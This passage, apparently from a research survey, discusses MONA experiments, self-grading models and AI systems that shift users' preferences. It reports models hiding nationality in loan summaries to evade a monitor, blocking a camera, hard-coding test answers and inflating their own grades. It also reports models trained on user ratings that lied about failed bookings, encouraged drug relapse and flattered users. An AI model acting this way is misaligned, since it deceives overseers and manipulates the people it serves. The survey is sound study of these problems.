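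The cause of this result is less clear. Filan (2025), interviewing David Lindner for a podcast, pointed out that trivial tests are also correct, so a grader that checked only correctness would give them full marks under MONA as well. Lindner agreed that MONA would then create no pressure against trivial tests, and the outcome would depend on what the model tends to write by default. He thought the grader probably had some preference for thorough tests despite its instructions. The team did not run the experiment with a grader that rewards correctness alone. Lindner defended the imperfect grader as a fair model of a person who can't fully evaluate the tests but finds ten near-identical ones odd.

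The setting was also artificial because the team told the model that it was a bad programmer and should write an incorrect solution. The model could already solve such problems, so this gave training something to improve. The team believes the instruction subtly changed how the model explored.

### Nationality hidden in a loan summary

In the second setting, a model summarises a loan application and then accepts or rejects it from the summary alone. A monitor, another language model, penalises any hint of the applicant's nationality in the summary. The team generated the data so that nationality always predicts the "correct" decision, while the applicant's income and expenses predict it 70% of the time. A decision earns +1 if it matches and −1 if it doesn't. An agent that ignores nationality can therefore average at most

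0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4,

and one that uses it can reach 1.

The ordinarily trained agents scored above 0.4 while the monitor's penalty stayed below 0.002 out of 1. They had learned to encode nationality in the tone of the summary. For a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, one agent wrote of a very low debt ratio. When the researchers changed only "Welsh" to "English", it warned of an extremely low margin. Swapping nationalities sharply reduced the ordinary agents' scores, which confirms that they were using nationality. The MONA agents scored about 0.4, and the swap did not change their scores.

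Under MONA, the model gets no reward for hiding nationality in the summary, because only the monitor rewards the first step. The second step still rewards exploiting any trace of nationality that gets into the summary by accident. When Filan raised this, Lindner guessed that the training was too weak or the model not good enough at decoding, and said that harder optimisation might bring the behaviour back. The first step was also easy, because each application contained only about five to ten relevant facts. The model could repeat these, so it wrote useful summaries without any reward for being useful. A task in which good early steps are difficult to recognise would be a much harder test of the overseer's foresight.

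### Blocking the camera

The third setting is a 4-by-4 gridworld with two boxes, a hole and a camera. Each box pushed into the hole earns 1 point, and every other step subtracts 0.01. The designers want only one box in the hole, so the camera ends the episode when it detects a box falling in. The agent can block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole. Episodes last at most 50 steps, so this earns at least 1.5, while pushing in one box as intended earns at most 1.

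Here the approval came from a policy that already did the task as intended. Agents that optimised one step at a time learned to deliver one box, and agents with longer horizons learned to block the camera. When the researchers added random noise to the approval, agents needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but some horizons still gave good performance without hacking. Without approval, agents needed a longer horizon to solve the task at all. When blocking the camera took two or three boxes, agents could use a longer horizon before hacking appeared.

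Another run tested whether MONA works only because the agent never happens to find the hack. Training started from a neural network that already blocked the camera every time, and MONA trained it to stop.

An agent's choice can switch back and forth as its planning horizon grows, so a longer horizon doesn't steadily trade safety for performance. Suppose one route gives rewards of 1, −10 and 100 over three steps, and another gives −1, 10 and −100. An agent that looks one step ahead takes the first route. If it looks two steps ahead, the totals are −9 and 9, so it takes the second. If it looks three steps ahead, the totals are 91 and −91, so it takes the first again. For the same reason, a short-sighted agent may begin a hack by accident if the first step happens to look good in itself.

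*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced the perfect approval with approval learned from examples. Two simple classifiers estimated how likely an action was to be intended behaviour and how likely it was to be hacking, and the agent's approval was the first estimate minus the second. The first two columns of figures come from data released by the DeepMind team, and the last comes from Heath's best run.

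| Outcome | Ordinary training | MONA, perfect approval | MONA, learned approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks the camera and scores twice | 91.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Delivers one box as intended | 7.7% | 99.9% | 11.9% |

The zero in the last column is weak evidence of safety, because an agent that rarely completes anything will also rarely complete a hack. Heath trained the agent for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original by his count, and ran most configurations only once. He says the classifiers may have been too poor to teach the agent anything. The study therefore doesn't settle whether a learned overseer can guide an agent to the intended behaviour, or whether hacking would return with longer training.

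### How much the overseer may know about outcomes

Approval that accounts for more of an action's later consequences makes the agent more capable, but it can reintroduce the hack. The DeepMind team ranks six ways of forming the approval, roughly from safest to least safe.

| How the overseer forms the approval | Hacks it can still reward |
|---|---|
| Predicts how it would finish the task itself after this action | very few, but it rejects any plan it could not carry out |
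| Predicts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on | those that look useful to the overseer |
| Asks a stronger forecaster, such as a prediction market | those that the forecaster foresees and the overseer doesn't recognise |
| Finishes the task itself, in a simulator or in reality, and scores the result | those that the agent can nudge the overseer into completing |
| Lets the agent finish in a simulator | any that work in the simulator |
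| Lets the agent finish in reality | all of them, since this is ordinary training |

The main experiments used the second method. The researchers also tried a version of the fourth in the loan setting, where a frozen copy of the model read each summary, made the decision, and gave the score used as approval. The agent learned to write summaries whose tone conveyed nationality, and the frozen copy responded to the tone. This happened without any intention to cooperate on the copy's part, because the agent only needed to be able to influence it through the summaries.

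Common practice in training language-model agents sits towards the bottom of the table. Assigning credit in long tasks is difficult, and *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) describes how researchers often score each step by working backwards from the final outcome. These scores resemble step-by-step approval, but they contain the outcome information that MONA excludes.

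Filan identified a less obvious failure, which needs no simulator. An overseer can foresee that an action will lead to high reward without foreseeing the bad means of getting it, and so approve the action. For example, an AI proposes an unusual corporate structure, and the overseer correctly predicts large profits without realising that they will come from something shady. An overseer that doesn't foresee the reward has no reason to approve, and one that foresees both the reward and the means disapproves. Lindner accepted the argument and agreed that a prediction market could fail in this way, but he expected overseers to be in one of these other two situations more often. He had no general method for avoiding the failure.

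An approver that predicts results better is safer only if its understanding of how those results come about keeps pace. The MONA paper proves that if approval perfectly predicts future reward under the best possible policy, MONA's agent is optimal by that same reward, so if the reward can be hacked, the optimal policy includes the hack.

### Plans the overseer cannot appreciate

Like Christiano's approval-directed chess player, an agent trained with MONA may miss brilliant moves. The DeepMind team gives the example of move 37 in the second game between the program AlphaGo and the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. The team thinks such a move would be difficult or impossible to learn with MONA.

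Filan, who follows computer Go, thought the example too pessimistic. Human players would not have chosen the move, but Lee and the commentators took it seriously once they saw it. Some opening moves that programs introduced were harder to appreciate, though even then a person could often see the point after playing the position forward about ten moves. Filan proposed training a Go program with MONA, using a strong amateur's judgement as the approval, to measure how far it would surpass its overseer. Lindner liked the idea, but they left it as a proposal.

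There is a theoretical reason to expect some improvement. If the approval is the value an expert would achieve by taking over after the action, then MONA's agent does at least as well as the expert, as measured by the observed reward. At each step it picks the action that leaves the expert in the best position to continue, and the expert's own action is always among the options. Lindner also argued from experience that he can recognise good research proposals he would not have thought of. MONA's agents would then be limited by what their overseers can recognise, which is more than the overseers can invent. The experiments so far don't show how much more.

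The team advised against using MONA on the systems of January 2025 because developers could still detect and patch most reward hacking. They recommended it for cases where a developer cannot tolerate even rare disguised failures and doesn't trust the monitor to catch them. They compared training against a weak monitor to using weak antibiotics, because it selects for the behaviour that the monitor misses, as in the loan experiment.

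### Hacks that fit into one step

MONA's agents found single-step hacks. In the programming setting, some wrote code that checked for each test input and returned the expected answer without solving the problem. A penalty for long code removed the incentive to do this, but it was an ordinary patch that depended on the designers knowing what to look for.

Lindner remarked that the usual way of training chat models on human feedback is already close to MONA, because it optimises one response at a time. Failures of that training therefore indicate what MONA leaves unsolved. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes a model for conversations with patients that was trained on single replies and learned to exploit the reward model that scored them, with tricks such as stacking several questions together. The model used some of the same tricks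 when it was trained over conversations of up to four replies with a simulated patient. Shortening the horizon would not have removed these tricks, since they already raised the reward within one reply.

The size of a step matters as much as the number of steps. Lindner would choose the largest step in which the model cannot cause catastrophic harm or set up a plan that people can't undo. For a very capable system that step may be short, and nobody knows how short. Each step also needs a rating, and he expected producing the ratings to cost more than a developer saves by not passing rewards back to earlier steps.

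A commenter on the post by Farquhar and colleagues worried that a computer-using agent would learn to please its judges without getting anything done. One of the method's designers replied that an overseer may well approve a wrong click, but would then see the history and approve going back, so the agent would be inefficient but still useful. He would also let the overseer see the immediate result of each action. His reply concerned weak agents. With a strong agent, the overseer's mistakes may no longer be isolated, because the agent is rewarded for finding them.

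### When the model grades itself

The extreme case of an unreliable overseer is one that the agent controls. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* tests this case with two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks: judging whether a film review is positive, doing single-digit arithmetic, and summarising a news article in one sentence. The researchers trained each model for 500 rounds under three conditions.

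- **Control.** An external measure of accuracy sets the reward.
- **Honest.** The model also grades its own answer, but the reward ignores the grade.
- **Selfgrade.** The model's grade is its reward.

The last two conditions use the same prompts, so a difference between them comes from what the grade controls. The theory predicts that the model will give itself the full grade of 1. If honest work earns at most 0.8 on average, a grade of 1 earns at least 0.2 more, whatever the answer was. This gain doesn't depend on later rewards, so a short horizon does not remove the incentive.

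On summarisation, Llama's reward under Selfgrade rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05, compared with about 0.20 in the control condition. The gap between average grade and average accuracy was about 0.92 for summaries under Selfgrade, but only about 0.20 for film reviews, where right and wrong are clearer. Mistral inflated its grades on arithmetic while keeping an accuracy of 0.75, so a model can learn to do a task and to inflate its grades at the same time.

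Separating the grade from the reward helped but did not make the grades accurate. Under the Honest condition, the gap was about 0.55 on summaries and near zero or negative on the other two tasks. By this measure, letting the grade set the reward accounts for about 0.37 of the 0.92 gap, and the rest is overconfidence that the model shows anyway. The Honest condition does not reward accurate grades, so there was little reason for the overconfidence to disappear. The researchers note that they tested only two fairly small models and one very simple form of manipulation.

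### A trained model need not pursue its reward

These results concern what training reinforces, which may differ from what the trained model aims at. Training strengthens whatever produced the rewarded behaviour. That might be a desire for reward, a habit, or some other aim that happened to lead to the same actions. Alex Turner made this objection in his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*.

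The objection weakens the case for worry as well as the remedies, because fewer models will tamper to get reward if models seldom come to want it for its own sake. But a model that acquired some other long-term aim could tamper with its feedback to protect that aim, even if its training never rewarded tampering. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that an agent's goals need not match its reward. They describe an agent that reasons about its situation and takes a single step that commits its later selves to its present goals. MONA doesn't reward that step, but training might still favour the kind of agent that takes it. They consider this a reasonable concern but don't expect it to happen, and trace it largely to Richard Ngo's 2020 arguments against myopic training.

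Lindner replies that such arguments usually start with a model that already plans against its overseers, whereas the method is meant to make such a model less likely to emerge. If no step towards a long-term hack earns more reward than the alternatives, training gives the model no incentive to develop the ability bit by bit. The camera experiment partly supports him, since MONA removed a hack that the network had already learned. But the network was small and played a box-pushing game, so the result can't show how a model that understands its own training would behave.

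The self-grading experiment is also limited evidence about aims. It shows that rewarding high grades leads to higher grades. The training rule would have reinforced high grading whether or not the model had any notion of reward, so the result is compatible with both views.

The objection has less force against designs in which an agent scores each plan and acts on the best one, because there the score does choose the action. A language model trained step by step has no identifiable component that does this. For such a model, a proof that an incentive is absent means that training does not reinforce tampering, and developers still have to test what the model does. The self-grading researchers warn that a model might inflate its grades even when they have no effect on its reward, if it understood how they affect people's trust, its deployment or its later training data. Their experiment could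 not detect this.

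## When the principal's preferences change

The designs so far take the principal's present preferences as the standard and treat any change in the reward settings as either tampering or correction. But people's preferences also change, and an agent they use every day may be part of the reason. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order fast food. The assistant has to choose which instruction to follow. If its training rewarded her future satisfaction, it may also have learned that soothing her worries pleases her more than urging her to eat well. She then ends up content with a diet that would have horrified her at the start.

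### One step, several scores

An ordinary Markov decision process gives each step one reward. Carroll and colleagues extend it to a dynamic-reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP), which adds a variable θ for the person's cognitive state. This covers whatever affects how the person rates events, such as preferences, beliefs and moods. Each θ has its own reward function, and the rule

T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ)

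gives the probabilities of the next state of the world and the next state of the person together. An action can therefore change both. Any version of the person can score any step, including steps that another version lives through, just as you can say today what you think of being happily deceived next year.

If no policy is best according to every version the person could become, the designer has to decide whose scores count. Carroll and colleagues call such cases normatively ambiguous. In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them makes him a believer from the next step on, and doing nothing returns him to his ordinary self. Ordinary Bob scores each step of doing nothing at +10 and each step of conspiracy content at −100, even for times when he would be a believer. The believer scores doing nothing at −100 and conspiracy content at +100.

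Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. The table applies them to ten steps that start with ordinary Bob.

| Objective | Whose scores count | Do nothing | Show conspiracies at every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Bob as he is at each step | 100 | 800 |
| Final | Bob as he is at the end | 100 | 1,000 |
| Initial | Bob as he was at the start | 100 | −1,000 |
| Natural shifts | Bob as he would have been without the system | 100 | −1,000 |
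| Constrained real-time | Bob as he is at each step, but the system must not alter how he develops | 100 | not allowed |
| Myopic | Bob as he is now, for the next step only | 10 | −100 |
| Privileged | the version the designer picks, here the believer | −1,000 | 1,000 |
| ParetoUD | every version, and none may do worse than with no system | allowed | not allowed |

Under the real-time objective, the system loses 100 points on the first step, while Bob still has his original preferences, and gains 100 on each of the other nine. By the third step, influencing Bob already gives the higher total, 100 against 30. Carroll and colleagues prove more generally that a real-time agent with a long enough horizon will bring about an irreversible change in a person if the changed person would give a higher average reward in the long run. The final objective is worse still, because influencing Bob gives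 the higher total after just one step.

Shortening the horizon protects Bob but not everyone. A user may enjoy clickbait now but trust the recommendations less afterwards. A system that looks only one step ahead serves the clickbait, while one that looks further ahead accounts for the lost trust and mostly avoids it.

Under the initial objective, the agent leaves ordinary Bob alone. But if Bob already believes in conspiracy theories when the agent learns his preferences, the objective scores conspiracy content at +1,000 and doing nothing at −1,000. If Bob then stopped believing by chance, the agent would make him a believer again. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Asking Bob about his preferences at regular intervals may not help, since a locked-in Bob would say he is happy as he is.

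### What the numbers leave out

In another example, an AI personal trainer can nudge Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone, to exercise. When tired, she scores being left alone at +10 and a nudge at −100. When energised, she scores them at −100 and +100. These numbers are the same as Bob's, yet many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana and the other system to leave Bob alone. No objective that depends only on these numbers can produce both results. Someone could object that the model leaves out what makes the two cases different. Carroll and colleagues reply that it would be very hard to elicit everything relevant from people and express it as rewards.

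The real-time objective also adds up scores from different versions of Bob as if they shared a scale. Multiplying all the believer's scores by 0.05 wouldn't change any of his choices, but showing conspiracies would then total −55 under the real-time objective and 50 under the final one, so doing nothing would score highest, at 100. A defender of real-time scoring could say that ordinary Bob would have scored being converted far below −100 if he really objected to it. But the believer could then raise his own scores in reply, and neither would ever have reason to stop.

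Constrained real-time and ParetoUD (short for "Pareto-efficient and unambiguously desirable") avoid harming Bob, but they also forbid the trainer from nudging Diana. In most of the examples, constrained real-time allows only doing nothing. This restriction is a serious drawback for systems such as tutors and therapy chatbots, whose purpose is to change people.

Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight objectives either can encourage undesirable influence or is too cautious. Designers have to choose between helping only where every version of the person agrees and making contestable judgements about which influence is acceptable. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of changing selves. Their examples are tiny and assume that the designer knows the preferences of every version of the person.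 They think this assumption strengthens their conclusion, because the difficulty remains even with full knowledge.

### Training on users' approval

Carroll and colleagues argue that common training methods resemble the objectives that encourage influence. Training recommender systems on clicks resembles the real-time objective, and training language models on ratings of finished answers resembles the final objective.

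Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what such training does to a language model. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which its developers had already trained to be safe, and had other language models play the users. In each round, the model talked to these users, and training reinforced the replies with especially good ratings and discouraged those with especially bad ones. Within a few rounds, the model had learned harmful behaviour:

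- **Therapy.** Users who wanted to return to drugs, violence or theft gave good ratings for encouragement, and the model learned to encourage them.
- **Booking.** The booking tool failed, which users could not see, and the model learned to tell them that the booking had gone through.
- **Advice.** Users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and more of them went ahead.
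- **Politics.** The model learned to agree strongly with whatever view the user held, however extreme.

The advice setting comes closest to Bob's case. Users who went ahead had a good experience and rated the rest of the conversation more highly, so the model gained by changing what people did. Williams and colleagues concede that this set-up is unrealistic. In the therapy setting, users already wanted the harmful thing and the model went along with it. Scoring by present preferences would not have prevented this, because those users wanted encouragement at the time.

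In a further test, only 2% of the therapy users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise them from signs of their character in the conversation, and it behaved properly with everyone else. It scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxicity.

The remedies Williams and colleagues tried only partly worked. Safety examples improved the model's test results but did little to stop the harmful behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped the lies about bookings, but the trained model then learned to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather.

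The same pattern appeared in Google's Gemma-2 models, but none of the experiments involved real users. The conversations lasted only one or two exchanges, and training over up to ten steps was too unstable to show more harm. The results are therefore good evidence that models learn to exploit people's ratings, but little evidence about whether they would learn to change people's values slowly.

A milder version of the problem has reached real users. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The model became excessively flattering, and OpenAI withdrew the update. The company said several changes may have contributed. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes its explanation that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. In an earlier statement, which *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*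 (2025) reproduces, OpenAI said it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of the model changes over time.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) studied real conversations with Anthropic's model Claude that had the potential to disempower the user, for instance by distorting their beliefs or values. In high-risk domains, such conversations tended to be more common in months when the domain was more popular. According to the paper, this doesn't show that users prefer these conversations, because other factors could explain the correlation.

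### The case for freezing preferences

If later approval is so easy to manipulate, the obvious alternative is to keep using the person's current preferences. *Resolving human inconsistency in a simple model* (Armstrong, 2017) considers this for someone who has long-term goals and short-term pleasures, and who discounts future pleasures more steeply than future progress towards the goals. Suppose the pleasures lose half their weight with each day of delay and the goals lose none. Today, a pleasure ten days away counts 1/1,024 as much as the same pleasure available now. When the day comes, it counts in full, so the person gives in and perhaps regrets it.

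Armstrong describes three ways an agent could serve this person, none of them ideal:

- **Freeze today's preferences.** On day ten, the agent still gives that day's pleasures 1/1,024 of their weight, so it soon removes almost all of them from the person's life.
- **Discount both at the same rate.** The person becomes consistent, but pleasures now weigh far more in long-term plans than they ever did.
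- **Keep the pattern of life.** The agent looks for a consistent set of preferences that would lead to roughly the same mix of effort and indulgence, if the person sees the indulgence as a quirk and not as a sin.

Vanessa Kosoy replied in a comment that freezing seems "the correct answer by definition". If you follow a utility function R and have to design an agent now, the agent that scores best by R is usually one that also follows R. The same reasoning leads an agent to protect its own reward function. It also answers the complaint that a frozen agent will frustrate your later selves, because R already includes whatever weight you think their frustration deserves.

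The argument is sound as advice to the person choosing now. But on day ten it applies equally to the day-ten person, who should want an agent that follows day-ten preferences. A designer therefore can't use it to decide which of the two should bind the other. Personalised assistants nevertheless build in such a choice. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that an assistant that aims at the user's currently inferred preferences treats them as if they would never change.

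Freezing R is also different from freezing the wishes a person would list if asked. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew, 2018) describes Giang, who values seriousness in everything and finds joking a waste of time, but wishes he valued frivolity a little more. An agent that served only his taste for serious films and friends would keep him from becoming the person he wants to be. If R includes his wish to change, under Kosoy's rule the agent should help him change.

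### Learning, regret and later approval

Scoring plans by the principal's current preferences is harder to defend when the principal expects to learn more about what they value. Pettigrew spent years deciding whether to adopt a child. He currently values the time he has for friends, but he has watched friends become parents and come to value time with their child more. He could reasonably think he might learn the same about himself. An agent tied to his current values would count every evening away from friends as a loss and advise against adoption.

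Later approval isn't a reliable guide either. One of Pettigrew's characters, Deborah, has a virus. If she becomes pregnant now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty, but if she waits three months there is no risk. If she doesn't wait, she will love that particular child and be glad she didn't. Few people would say this future gladness justifies the choice, but an objective that scores by final preferences counts it in full. If another character, Cheragh, writes a novel, her literary standards will rise above what it achieves and she will wish she hadn't bothered. If she doesn't write it, she will keep her present standards and wish she had, so an agent that tries to do whatever she will later approve of can't succeed.

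Pettigrew's own answer is to give past, present and future selves a say. He treats himself, Pettigrew writes, as a collective of selves with different values. A person should rely on present beliefs about what will happen but score each outcome by a weighted average of the utilities:

V(a) = Σ P(s) × Σ αᵢ × Uᵢ(s),

where P(s) is the probability of state s if the person chooses option a, Uᵢ is the utility function of the self at time i, and the weights αᵢ add up to 1.

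Suppose Aneri can become a conservation officer, which scores 8 by her present values, or a police officer, which scores 4. If she joins the police, she will come to value conformity more and will score the job at 9. If she becomes a conservation officer, she will keep her present values. (The case is Pettigrew's, but the scores are invented.) If her present values get weight w and her future values get 1 − w, the police job is worth 4w + 9(1 − w), which exceeds 8 only if w is below 0.2. Kosoy's rule sets w to 1, and the final objective sets it to 0.

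Anyone who uses this rule has to choose the weights, and Pettigrew devotes the second half of his book to that problem. The rule also needs a common scale for the different selves. He compares using different scales to calculating the Earth's average temperature from Celsius readings in one hemisphere and Fahrenheit readings in the other. The choice can also depend on how much detail the options include. In his example of adopting a child who may turn out to be introverted or extroverted, adoption is worth 2 if the description ignores temperament and 0 if it includes it, while not adopting is worth 1 either way, so the added detail reverses the choice. His remedy is to describe the options in enough detail to cover everything that any past, present or possible future self cares about. It is hard for a person to know all of this about themselves, and harder for an AI system to know it about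 its user.

Pettigrew's theory is about people choosing for themselves. An agent that used it to choose for someone else could raise its score by creating selves that are easy to please. Suppose Bob's present self has weight w and the self that results from the system's choice has weight 1 − w. Showing him conspiracies for ten steps is then worth −1,000w + 1,000(1 − w), which is more than the 100 for leaving him alone whenever w is below 0.45. A designer could give less weight to selves that result from manipulation, but would need to know what counts as manipulation.

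### Causing, blocking and ignoring a change

An agent scored by its principal's current preferences may still have a reason to cause or block a change in those preferences. It gets no credit for satisfying the new preferences, but they affect what the principal does. The earlier result that an agent would ignore changes to its own reward settings assumed that those settings are private, which a person's preferences aren't.

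Carroll and colleagues give the example of Charlie, who aims to drink two units of water a day but always drinks one less than he aims for. He loses 1 point each day he misses his target. The AI can frighten him about dehydration so that he aims for three units and drinks two. This result scores 0 under his original preferences, which is an improvement, but the new, anxious Charlie scores it at −5. An agent that acts on Charlie's initial preferences therefore frightens him.

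A TI-ignoring agent that replans each day by Charlie's latest preferences would scare him again once he aimed for three units, so that he would aim for four and drink three. Even ParetoUD allows the first scare, because every version of Charlie would rather he drank two units than one.

Scoring plans by current preferences can also give an agent a reason to block a change in those preferences. Carroll and colleagues imagine a robot that cooks with a human player in a version of the video game *Overcooked*. The player enjoys a task more after doing it and at first cares only about plates. If the player is about to pick up an onion, which would help the team, a robot that serves the player's initial preferences has a reason to get in the way, because the player might come to like onions and handle fewer plates. A robot that serves real-time preferences instead has a reason to block the plates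 until the player comes to like onions, because a soup takes three onions but only one plate, so someone who likes onions has more to enjoy.

An agent with no incentive to influence people can still influence them. Carroll and colleagues say that a system influences someone if the person's preferences develop differently than they would have without it. This definition includes side effects, which the proofs about incentives don't cover. For example, a recommender that has no goal for its users' tastes still shapes them through what it shows.

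A present-preferences rule thus permits all three kinds of behaviour, and which one occurs depends on how the person would act after the change. The rule doesn't distinguish changes the person should welcome from those they shouldn't. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), which examines people whose moral judgements shift over time, suggests that an AI's response should depend on the cause of the change. The AI should follow a change that reflects a well-formed preference, but it might ignore one that occurs because the person has stopped weighing all the information. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues similarly that a standard based only on satisfying expressed preferences can't distinguish a system that respects people's agency from one that shapes what they want.

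Carroll and colleagues suggest that people's reward functions could rate the move from one cognitive state to another, as well as what happens in each state. Ordinary Bob could then object to being converted, and tired Diana could welcome being energised, even though their other scores match. But the designer would still have to decide whether to use the rating from before or after the change, because Bob the believer may be grateful for his conversion.
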